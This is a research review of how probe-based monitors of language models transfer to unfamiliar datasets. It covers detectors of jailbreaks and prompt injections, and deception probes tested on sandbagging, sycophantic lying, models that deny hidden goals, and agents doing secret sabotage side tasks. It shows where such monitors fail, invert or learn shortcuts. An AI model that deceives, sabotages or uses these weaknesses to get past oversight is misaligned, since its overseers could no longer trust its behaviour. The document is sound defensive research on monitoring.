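When probes that detect malicious prompts score above 0.99 on new examples from their training datasets, they often score 0.08 to 0.18 lower on a dataset from another source. Deception probes vary more. Some still score above 0.95 on unfamiliar datasets, others fall to chance, and a few rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. These results come from single probes, so they show how each member of an ensemble would perform before averaging.

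### Eighteen datasets of malicious and benign prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a tool's output). The benign prompts range from office emails to everyday questions. Fomin's probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the user's message.

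Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Examples from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) prevents this by holding out one whole dataset in each round. Two of the datasets use the same instructions to the model, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds.

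| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC under LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) scores as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, with the smallest slightly ahead of Llama, but under LODO the smallest is 8.3 points behind Llama. Scores on official test sets also overstate how well a probe does on a new dataset. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on the six that were available, because their prompts have the same source as the training prompts.

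The true gap may be somewhat larger. For models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer and token position by LODO accuracy, so that choice used the held-out datasets. An audit also found that 10.5% of the benchmark is exact duplicates across datasets, all benign, so a probe's training data may have included part of its test set.

However, Fomin's method of computing the LODO score may exaggerate the loss. An AUROC needs both classes, and 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds. Each round has its own probe, and if one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own test prompts well.

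Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling, but accuracy depends on the threshold. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when Fomin held out the whole dataset from training.

| Dataset | Content | Test set from a familiar source | Whole dataset held out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
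| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% benign | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Office emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% benign | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% benign | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps are uncertain. The large gaps are serious. On Jayavibhav, where guessing would be right half the time, the probe loses more than half of its advantage over guessing.

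Results on the other datasets vary even more. When each dataset was held out, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The InjecAgent result also depended on the model and the layer: the Gemma-3-27B probe caught every attack, the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none, and a Llama-3.3-70B probe caught 28.7% at a middle layer and 64.8% at the last layer.

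### Twenty-nine datasets and five probe designs

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the comparison with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. All its probes use the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In cross-validation, the linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998.

Under LODO, they compared it with four other designs. One averages the activations of the last 16 tokens and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The other three are small neural networks that process every token and combine the results using a plain average, learned attention weights, or maxima. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both classes, so the AUROC columns cover those seven. The accuracy column covers all the prompts.

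| Probe | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation between datasets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.164 | 77.5% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.127 | 80.0% |
| Neural, plain average | 0.844 | 0.131 | 79.8% |
| Neural, attention | 0.918 | 0.057 | 81.0% |
| Neural, maxima | 0.879 | 0.084 | 82.1% |

On new datasets, even the best design scores 8 points below the linear probe's score on familiar data, and the linear probe loses 18 points. This is consistent with the smaller loss of 8.4 points that Fomin reports for the same model and layer, because Fomin's pooled score includes datasets with only one class, several of which are easy, while the mean here covers only datasets in which the probe must separate attacks from benign prompts.

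Accuracy depends more on which dataset is held out of training than on the probe's design. The five designs differ by less than 5 percentage points in overall accuracy, but the linear probe's accuracy ranges from 0.4% to 100% across held-out datasets.

The detection rate fell much further than the AUROC. At a false positive rate of 1%, the linear probe detected 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation but an average of 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets. The rate was 93.5% on SafeGuard and 0.5% on AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on AI agents. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each held-out dataset using its labels, so a shift in the overall level of the scores cannot explain the fall.

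Some of the failures seem to come from the probe learning a shortcut. The linear probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, but it also flagged 99.6% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT and 92.7% of the harmless requests in xLAM, both of which consist of ordinary tool use. The probe may have learned to classify text about tool calls as malicious, which would catch the attacks in InjecAgent without detecting what makes them malicious. David and colleagues conclude more generally that their probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

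### Why a random split hides the loss

A random split puts examples from the same dataset in both training and test data, so anything that identifies the dataset can help predict the label. With the sizes and shares of malicious prompts that Fomin lists for the 17 datasets, a rule that scored each prompt only by the malicious share of its dataset would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of 0.974. It would have no basis for scoring prompts from a new dataset.

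Activations contain enough information to approximate this rule. Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify each prompt's dataset from the last layer's activations, and it was right for 89% of the prompts. This does not prove that the malicious-prompt probe uses the same information, but cross-validation would not penalise it for doing so.

Probes can most easily rely on dataset-specific features when a dataset contains only one class, because recognising the dataset is then enough to predict the label. But Fomin still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both classes. In such a dataset, a probe can learn differences in how the two classes were produced, such as a template that appears only in the attacks.

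The same thing can happen with a single deception dataset. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* uses examples in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe's AUROC was nearly the same whether or not the model had lied. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it was 0.998 on the examples with lies and 0.999 on those without, and for a model with 27 billion, it was 1.000 and 0.998. The probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or the kind of system prompt. A random split into training and test data can't show which, because the kind of prompt matches the label in both sets.

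### Deception probes that transferred and deception probes that inverted

Deception appears to be hard to detect across datasets. Kirch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, tested probes for eight language-model behaviours. AUROC fell most for deception when the test data came from a different domain. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, five deception probes scored between 0.571 and 0.722 on unfamiliar data. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive examples.

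Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on pairs of simple factual claims, honest and dishonest, and tested them on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging with Llama-3.3-70B, getting AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. This is substantial transfer, because a trader's report or a deliberately wrong exam answer looks very different from a one-sentence claim.

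In 2026, a researcher informally tested a similar method on five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one of the three scenario datasets and tested it on the other two. On new examples from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 cross-dataset tests, the mean was 0.468, and 11 values were below 0.5.

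The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC from role-play to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

Even the highest of these is 14 standard errors below 0.5, so chance variation among the examples cannot plausibly explain them. Multiplying the scores by −1 would give AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but one would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign is wrong. The five inversions do not fully explain the poor average, because the other 25 tests average only 0.52.

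Several limits keep this from being a verdict on deception probes in general.

- Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and the smaller models only processed them. A probe on a 1B model may not find any trace of an intention to deceive, because that model did not produce the lie.
- Role-play responses are free dialogue, while sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on new sandbagging examples in every model, even the smallest, which suggests an easy cue in the format or wording.
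- Three datasets give six pairs of training and test data. Repeating those pairs on five models gives 30 numbers but still covers only six changes of dataset.
- The probes all used one relative depth, 27.5% of the way through the model.

Yoo and Skapars found no inversion with the same pair of datasets and the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe used layer 15, about halfway through the model. They compared it with target-trained probes, which learn from labelled examples of the test dataset and so show how well a linear probe could do on it.

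| Test dataset | Trained on role-play | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 or 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 or 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The two insider trading scores from probes trained on the target dataset are so close that it matters little which is higher. The activations evidently contain the information needed to separate honest from deceptive responses in all three datasets, but the role-play probe combines that information in a way that works poorly for two of them.

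The two tests used different layers and different responses, and either or both could explain the difference between 0.606 and 0.157 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because earlier work had found it best for transfer in this model, whereas the informal test copied the relative depth that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used in a much larger model. Whatever the cause, the inversion does not always occur with this model and these two topics.

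*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also reports inversions, with a lowest cross-dataset AUROC of 0.147. It attributes such results to the geometry of the representations rather than to a mismatch between the best layers for the two datasets.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested small neural lie-detection probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, varying how many of the model's layers a probe could use. Access to more layers did not always help the probes detect types of lie that were absent from training.

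### A transfer matrix for truth and lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between more kinds of falsehood. It used new or adapted datasets of true and false statements of five types: definitions (such as "A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. It also used two datasets about lying.

- In sycophantic lying, the model first answers a science or mathematics question. It then sees the question again with a message from a supposed expert who prefers a different answer, and changes its own answer to agree.
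- In expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Since the user now expects false statements, a true statement counts as the lie.

In the main results, which are for Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Probe designs from earlier work, including that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also failed on these two datasets.

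Transfer in the opposite direction was also weak. A probe trained on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitions. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Its scores were inverted because the "lies" in its training data are true statements. A probe that learns to detect literal truth from that data will give high scores to true statements everywhere, including in datasets where they aren't labeled as lies.

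The good transfer scores among the five types are probably slightly too high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, pooling and regularisation by cross-domain scores on those same types. They did not use the two lying datasets to make those choices, so the failures on them are cleaner evidence.

A probe trained on all the datasets together scored well on all of them, which shows that the activations contain a common direction. Because the probe had training examples of every type of lie, this result doesn't show that it would transfer to a new type.

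Scores also fell after the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes for factual and other truths reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B's family and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B models, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A probe tested on one version of a model may therefore transfer differently on another.

Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe transfers to another dataset by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the test dataset. Their similarity measure gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which weights all directions equally.

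The weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe's scores agree with those of a probe trained on the target dataset, it will rank the examples about as well. The measure therefore shows that the failure lies in the direction the first probe learned, but not why training produced that direction. Computing it also requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

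### Earlier tests of truth probes

Researchers found both outcomes in 2024. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. They tested the probes on TruthfulQA and on eight other datasets. The last row of the table gives the result of asking the model whether an answer was correct.

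| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The better probe scores 19 percentage points higher than asking the question on TruthfulQA, the familiar dataset, but 9 points lower on the others. A comparison on TruthfulQA alone would therefore have favored the probe, even though asking the question works better on the other datasets.

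*How well do truth probes generalise?*, also from 2024, reports more optimistic results. For the chat version of Llama-2-13B, it compares about 1,500 probes built with eight methods on 18 datasets and at ten layers. It measures recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among the probes from the middle and later layers, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best one averaged 92.8%.

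Recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look good. If the best target-trained probe is right 60% of the time on a dataset with two classes, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, recovers 83% of that accuracy. Guessing reaches the 80% mark whenever the target-trained accuracy is 62.5% or less. When the best probe is nearly perfect, guessing recovers only about half. Readers of the post raised this problem, and its author replied that the target-trained accuracies had looked sensible but did not include them in the report.

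Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for the way the activations vary together, transferred clearly worse than the other methods. An author of one of the papers behind the datasets commented that it improved scores on familiar data but generalised worse than the plain difference of means. As with Liu and colleagues, the methods' ranking on familiar data was a poor predictor of their ranking on new data.

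### What the successful transfers have in common

Shared format explains some of the successful transfer between datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?* took its 18 datasets from three papers, each with its own style of prompt, and the datasets formed three clusters that matched those papers. Four of Ying and colleagues' five types of truth use the same exchange, in which a user asks for a fact and the assistant gives one. In *Rift* (2026), an extreme case, probes on a 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 transferred between lies about different subjects, such as geography and science, with all six cross-subject AUROCs at 1.000. The subjects shared one template for eliciting lies, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

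Training on a similar dataset can have the same effect. When Fomin held out the two datasets of direct harmful requests one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of the requests. When he held out both together, it caught 44.6%. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other material, holding out the whole category rather than one dataset at a time changed the result by only about one percentage point, perhaps because the datasets in those categories had little in common.

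How well a probe transfers also depends on what the labels mean, separately from the format. In both sycophantic lying and sandbagging, a model gives an answer other than its best one, but it does so to go along with a user in the first case and to follow an instruction to fail in the second. A probe that tracks whether a sentence is literally true can work on both, one or neither, depending on how the datasets' makers define honesty.

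Format and label cannot explain everything, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues changed the format completely and still got scores of at least 0.96. Their training pairs may have helped. If an honest and a dishonest example match in topic, length and style, those features cannot predict the label, so the probe has fewer shortcuts to learn. The role-play dataset lacks this safeguard. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with the informal test does not establish it, because the model, text and training data all differ.

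Model size may also affect how well probes transfer, but the evidence is mixed. In Fomin's tests, probes transferred worse on models with 2 and 4 billion parameters than on those with 8 and 27 billion. However, Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.910 under LODO, almost the same as the 8B model's 0.912. Ying and colleagues also found a similar pattern of successes and failures in their 8B and 70B models. The commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, however, saw better transfer in larger versions of Llama-2, between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

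The choice of layer can matter as much as any of these. On BIPIA, a dataset of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, Fomin's held-out accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 14.2% at layer 25 and 63.1% at layer 31. On InjecAgent, the same two layers gave 100% and 98.9%. No layer was best on every dataset, so a layer that scores well on one held-out dataset can still fail on another.

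## What has happened when ensembles of probes were tested on other datasets?

In the most direct test, an ensemble beat a single probe on average across held-out benchmarks, but did worse in five of the twelve held-out comparisons. With one language model, the ensemble's advantage shrank from 4.7 points on familiar data to 0.7 points on held-out benchmarks. With another, it was 3.5 points on familiar data and 3.9 on held-out benchmarks.

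That test comes from Jiao and Anderson. Three other accounts from 2026 each lack part of the comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared an ensemble with more complex designs on new datasets, but not with a single linear probe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared ensembles with single probes but did not hold out a dataset from another source. EleutherAI tested single probes on many new datasets but did not average the probes.

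### Six agent benchmarks, each held out in turn

Jiao and Anderson's probes read trajectories, which are records of AI agents using software tools. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, for example if the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a note and emails private data to a stranger. The six benchmarks contain 9,487 trajectories, and each has its own definition of "unsafe".

The candidate probes differ in layer, in how they pool tokens and in the strength of the penalty on large weights. Forward selection starts with an empty ensemble and at each step adds the probe that most improves the ensemble's mean score on validation data. It can add the same probe again, which gives that probe more weight. The search makes up to 5, 10 or 20 additions and keeps the best ensemble it found along the way. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities.

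The paper reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe trajectories. The F1 score for unsafe trajectories is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged trajectories that are unsafe and the share of unsafe trajectories that the probe flags. The score for safe trajectories is calculated the same way. Flagging trajectories by coin flip would score about 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories. Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a trajectory.

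In the first test, each of the six benchmarks supplied training, validation and test examples. The ensemble raised the mean macro-F1 from 80.7% to 85.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 81.6% to 85.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. TraceSafe, a benchmark whose makers altered safe trajectories to make them unsafe, accounted for 40% of the total gain with Qwen and 49% with Llama.

In the second test, Jiao and Anderson held out each benchmark in turn and trained on the other five, about 7,900 trajectories. They chose the ensemble without using the held-out benchmark, by leaving out each of the five training benchmarks in turn. The next table gives macro-F1 in percent. The Llama ensemble's score on TraceSafe is calculated from the ensemble's mean.

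| Held-out benchmark | Qwen, single probe | Qwen, ensemble | Lift | Llama, single probe | Llama, ensemble | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 85.4 | 90.1 | +4.7 | 89.1 | 90.7 | +1.6 |
| TraceSafe | 41.7 | 48.3 | +6.6 | 51.0 | about 48 | about −3 |
| ATBench | 59.8 | 60.4 | +0.6 | 45.1 | 58.5 | +13.4 |
| ASSEBench | 73.5 | 72.9 | −0.6 | 71.7 | 72.2 | +0.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 56.2 | 55.8 | −0.4 | 47.5 | 58.9 | +11.4 |
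| AgentDojo | 58.8 | 52.1 | −6.7 | 45.5 | 44.8 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 62.6 | 63.3 | +0.7 | 58.3 | 62.2 | +3.9 |

Holding out the benchmark lowers scores far more than averaging the probes raises them. With Qwen, the single probe drops 18 points and the ensemble drops 22. The 95% interval around each mean is about one point either way, so Qwen's 0.7-point gain from averaging could be noise. Llama's gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty from the sample of trajectories.

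The ensemble's entire gain on Llama comes from two benchmarks, ATBench and OpenAgentSafety, where the single probe scored below chance and the ensemble scored about nine points above chance. On the other four benchmarks, the ensemble was slightly worse on average. Neither the single probe nor the ensemble was useful on AgentDojo, where 82% of the trajectories are safe and a rule that labels everything safe would score 45.1%.

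Part of these gains may come from a better threshold rather than better ranking. The single probe always flags probabilities above 0.5, whereas Jiao and Anderson selected the ensemble's threshold rule on validation data. A probe could rank every unsafe trajectory above every safe one and still score only 33% on a balanced benchmark if it gave them all probabilities below 0.5. The AUROC on each held-out benchmark would show whether ranking improved, but the paper doesn't report it.

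None of Jiao and Anderson's probes or ensembles scored above 51.0% on TraceSafe when it was held out of training. This may be because the training data had few examples of TraceSafe's most common hazard, a problem that averaging probes cannot fix. In 630 of TraceSafe's 1,080 unsafe trajectories, the agent's action does not fit the description of the tool it calls. Among the other benchmarks that label the type of hazard, only ATBench has such cases, and it has at most 74. Jiao and Anderson also found that language models represent unsafe tool use and openly harmful content along nearly perpendicular directions, so training a probe on one does little to help it detect the other.

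The paper's best held-out means, 65.7% with Qwen and 63.5% with Llama, come from its multi-layer readout. This readout is also an ensemble, because forward selection combines several classifiers, some of them small neural networks, that each read many layers jointly. The paper does not report how any one of these classifiers performs alone on a held-out benchmark, so its results don't show how much of the benefit comes from averaging and how much from reading layers jointly. With Qwen, most of the readout's advantage over the plain ensemble comes from ASSEBench, where the readout scored 84.3% and the plain ensemble scored 72.9%.

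Some trajectories also occur in more than one benchmark. Jiao and Anderson kept the copies together when they split the data for the first test. They do not describe doing this for the second, so some training data may have included trajectories from the held-out benchmark. That would raise the scores of both the single probe and the ensemble.

They also fitted probes to versions of both language models that they had fully fine-tuned to detect unsafe trajectories. With these versions, the ensemble's gain over a single probe was smaller, at 2.1 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama. This test used only familiar benchmarks, so it provides no evidence about whether the gain transfers to new datasets.

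### Averaging six layers or reading them jointly

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an ensemble of six linear probes, each on a different layer, on their FIBS dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts the model's knowledge. In a typical example, the model gives a false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the model answers yes.

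The ensemble averages the probabilities from its member probes. It includes a probe only if the probe's training loss is below 0.6, compared with 0.69 for constant guessing. The probes from all six layers qualified, with a highest loss of 0.51, so the ensemble is a plain average of all six. The selection used no test data.

The study compares this ensemble with two probes that use the same six layers jointly. The covariance probe joins the activations of all six layers at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and classifies the text by their averages and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers.

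Two of the test environments involve sabotage by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena, an agent receives an ordinary task from the user, such as paying back friends after a trip, and in half of the runs it also receives a secret side task. BashArena uses the same setup with system administration tasks. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's score when the answer is "No" with its score when the answer is "Yes". They label every step from the first sabotaging action onwards as positive.

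On SHADE-Arena, the designs' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 on most of the larger models. The exception was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on which the joint probes reached 0.98 and the linear ensemble 0.89. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider on BashArena, where the joint probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the question, while the linear ensemble and a similar ensemble of small neural networks scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

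The differences in detection rate on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false positive rate are larger and go in both directions. The table covers five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Linear ensemble | Covariance probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.6% | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
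| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

A joint probe had the highest detection rate on seven of the nine models. The linear ensemble was best on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the largest of Nvidia's three models in the test, and the ensemble of neural networks was best on Nemotron-3 Nano, the smallest. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so these rates do not include the harm from using a threshold that was set on other data and no longer fits.

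Performance on familiar data would not have predicted the result for Nemotron-3 Ultra. With this model, both joint probes had an AUROC above 0.997 on new examples from FIBS, while the members of the linear ensemble averaged 0.969. The paper does not give the ensemble's own AUROC on those examples, which may be higher than its members' average.

Three further tests measured how well probes recognise falsehoods that the transcript alone does not reveal. In one, models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal deny having it, and the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 over eight such models. In another, the model gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, and then a hint leads it to give a different one. The joint probes consistently beat the linear ensemble on this test. In the third, models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely.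 On every model except the smallest, all the designs, including the linear ensemble, had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap on Kimi K3. Kimi K3's transcripts include the agent's earlier reasoning, while the other models' transcripts omit it. But restoring the reasoning in the Nemotron-3 transcripts did not put the joint probes ahead. Poorly chosen training settings are not an obvious cause either. The team had tuned the settings on another model, but repeating the search on Kimi K3 led to the same settings for the linear probes.

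The linear ensemble and the joint probes still differ in several ways besides whether they read layers jointly. The linear ensemble uses the activations at a single token near the end of the text, while the joint probes use every token of the last question and answer. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble has about 43,000 trainable parameters, the covariance probe 5.5 million and the axial probe 8.1 million. The ensemble's linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate in the search, so a wider search might have strengthened the ensemble.

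The team also compared three follow-up questions on the test transcripts and used a more specific one for BashArena because it reduced false alarms. On Kimi K3, this change raised the linear ensemble's AUROC by as much as 12 points. The scores are therefore not from strictly held-out data as defined here, although every design used the same question.

The study shows that a plain average over layers can work well on data from very different sources. But none of the four designs is a linear probe on one layer, so the study doesn't show whether the average beats its best or its typical member on that data.

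### Can a weighted sum avoid a misleading feature?

Canavan and colleagues asked whether an ensemble can find the property a researcher wants when the data contain a more prominent one. They mostly trained probes without labels, to imitate tasks where people cannot judge which answer is right.

For each claim, they write a question about whether it is true, add "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and record the activations for both. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". The remaining difference between the two should mostly reflect whether the claim is true. A probe projects this difference onto a direction to get a score.

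The ensembles combine either random directions or principal components, which are the directions along which the differences vary most. An ensemble's score is a weighted sum of its members' scores. The baselines include one random direction and the first principal component alone, and a probe trained with labels is the ceiling. All the probes in these tests use the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which the team had chosen because another unsupervised method did best there on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

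Because all the members use the same layer, the ensemble is only a way to search for the direction of a single linear probe, and the result depends entirely on the weights.

Suppose the first principal component averages 2 for claims from one political side and −2 for claims from the other, while the second averages 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. Each has independent noise with variance 1, and truth does not depend on political side. The first component then separates true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.5, the second with 0.92, and their plain sum with 0.71. An ensemble can therefore do much better than the first component, but it comes close to 0.92 only if it gives that component very little weight.

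On real data, ensembles improved performance occasionally but not reliably. On LIAR, a collection of political statements, most unsupervised methods sorted the statements by political leaning, although the prompt asked for something else. The ensemble of principal components avoided this mistake. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the same kind of ensemble made a similar mistake and sorted the comments by toxicity, the prominent feature.

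The post reporting these results does not explain why they differ, but the way the ensemble is built suggests two possible reasons. On LIAR, the wanted property and political leaning may lie mostly in different components, so suitable weights can separate them. On Civil Comments, the wanted property may lie largely outside the chosen components, in which case no weights can recover it. Or the components may contain the property, but the procedure that sets the weights may favour toxicity. Training a probe with labels on the same components would distinguish these two cases. A high score would mean the weights are at fault, while a low score would mean the components lack the property.

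These tests involve a shortcut within one dataset, which is only part of the problem of transfer. They still count against a general claim that ensembles avoid relying on shortcuts, since the same method succeeded on one dataset and failed on the next. They provide little evidence about averaging ordinary labelled probes, because those probes, unlike most random directions, already separate the classes on the training data.

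### Inverted probes and a probe used only on condition

EleutherAI took part in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026 by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. The 19 teams that submitted detectors worked with three families of language models, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, most of them difference-of-means probes fitted to the organisers' development data. Probes often did well on that data but fell towards chance, or inverted, on the leaderboard's data.

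After the competition, the team ran five of its probes on 28 datasets with 6,168 examples in total. The datasets cover factual lies, secret keeping, sandbagging, hallucinations and concealment by AI agents, among other things. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one.

With 28 datasets, some inversions will look significant by luck, so the count of five out of five is less decisive than it sounds. If a probe were at chance on all 28 and each test had a 2.5% risk of a false inversion, the probability of at least one would be 51%. The post does not mention correcting for this. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, however, because all five probes inverted and the post describes several cases in which deceptive examples systematically scored lower than honest ones.

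EleutherAI did not test the five probes as an ensemble. Averaging them could worsen the inversions or outweigh them, depending on whether the probes invert on the same datasets. The count alone is not enough to determine this.

The team's final detector combined one linear probe with two judgements from language models. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, acted as a judge of whether the suspect model's reply was deceptive. The suspect model also judged its own reply, which was presented in the third person as part of an audit. The detector gave these two judgements equal weight. It used the linear probe only if the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claim that it could check. The team set the conditions for this simple form of routing by hand.

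The competition supplied two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the three model families. The organisers' probes are three baseline methods, and their scores are shown as a range from worst to best.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' probes | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, judge only | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, judge, self-evaluation and conditional probe | 0.987 | 0.903 |

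The extra evidence raised the mean AUROC by about two points on each dataset, but with Nemotron on Notus, the score fell from 0.923 to 0.905. EleutherAI does not report the detector's score without the probe, so the self-evaluation may account for the entire gain. One of the organisers' probes reached 0.989 with Qwen on Iris but only 0.480 with the same model family on Notus.

These scores are not held-out by the definition used here, because EleutherAI built about 290 versions of its detectors and used leaderboard results to decide what to try next. The team found that two submissions with leaderboard scores only a few thousandths apart could behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception, so it assembled its 28 datasets to check robustness before the private test.

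The team now thinks it should have used several narrow probes. One might detect very short replies, another factual errors, and a third a change of mind partway through a conversation. Their outputs would determine which specialised detector is used to check a suspect statement. EleutherAI has not reported a test of this design. The competition's final ranking depends on a private test set, and the organisers had not announced the results when EleutherAI published its account. Those results could show whether the complete detector works on new data, but a single overall score would not show how much its probe contributed.

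## How should datasets be split so that the test measures transfer?

To measure transfer, researchers should hold out a whole dataset and use only the others to train the probes and make every choice about the ensemble. A random split lets a probe benefit from anything that identifies a dataset. An ensemble also involves many choices, such as its members and their weights, and test data can influence the result through any of them. Nested leave-one-dataset-out testing addresses both problems. An outer loop holds out the test dataset, and an inner loop holds out each remaining dataset in turn to make the choices.

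### Five ways to split the data

| Held-out unit | What the score measures | What can still inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Performance on more text from the same datasets | Near-copies in the training data, and anything that identifies the dataset |
| Groups that share a template or source item | Performance on new items from the same datasets | The format and style of each dataset |
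| Whole datasets (LODO) | Transfer to a dataset from another source | A training dataset that closely resembles the test dataset |
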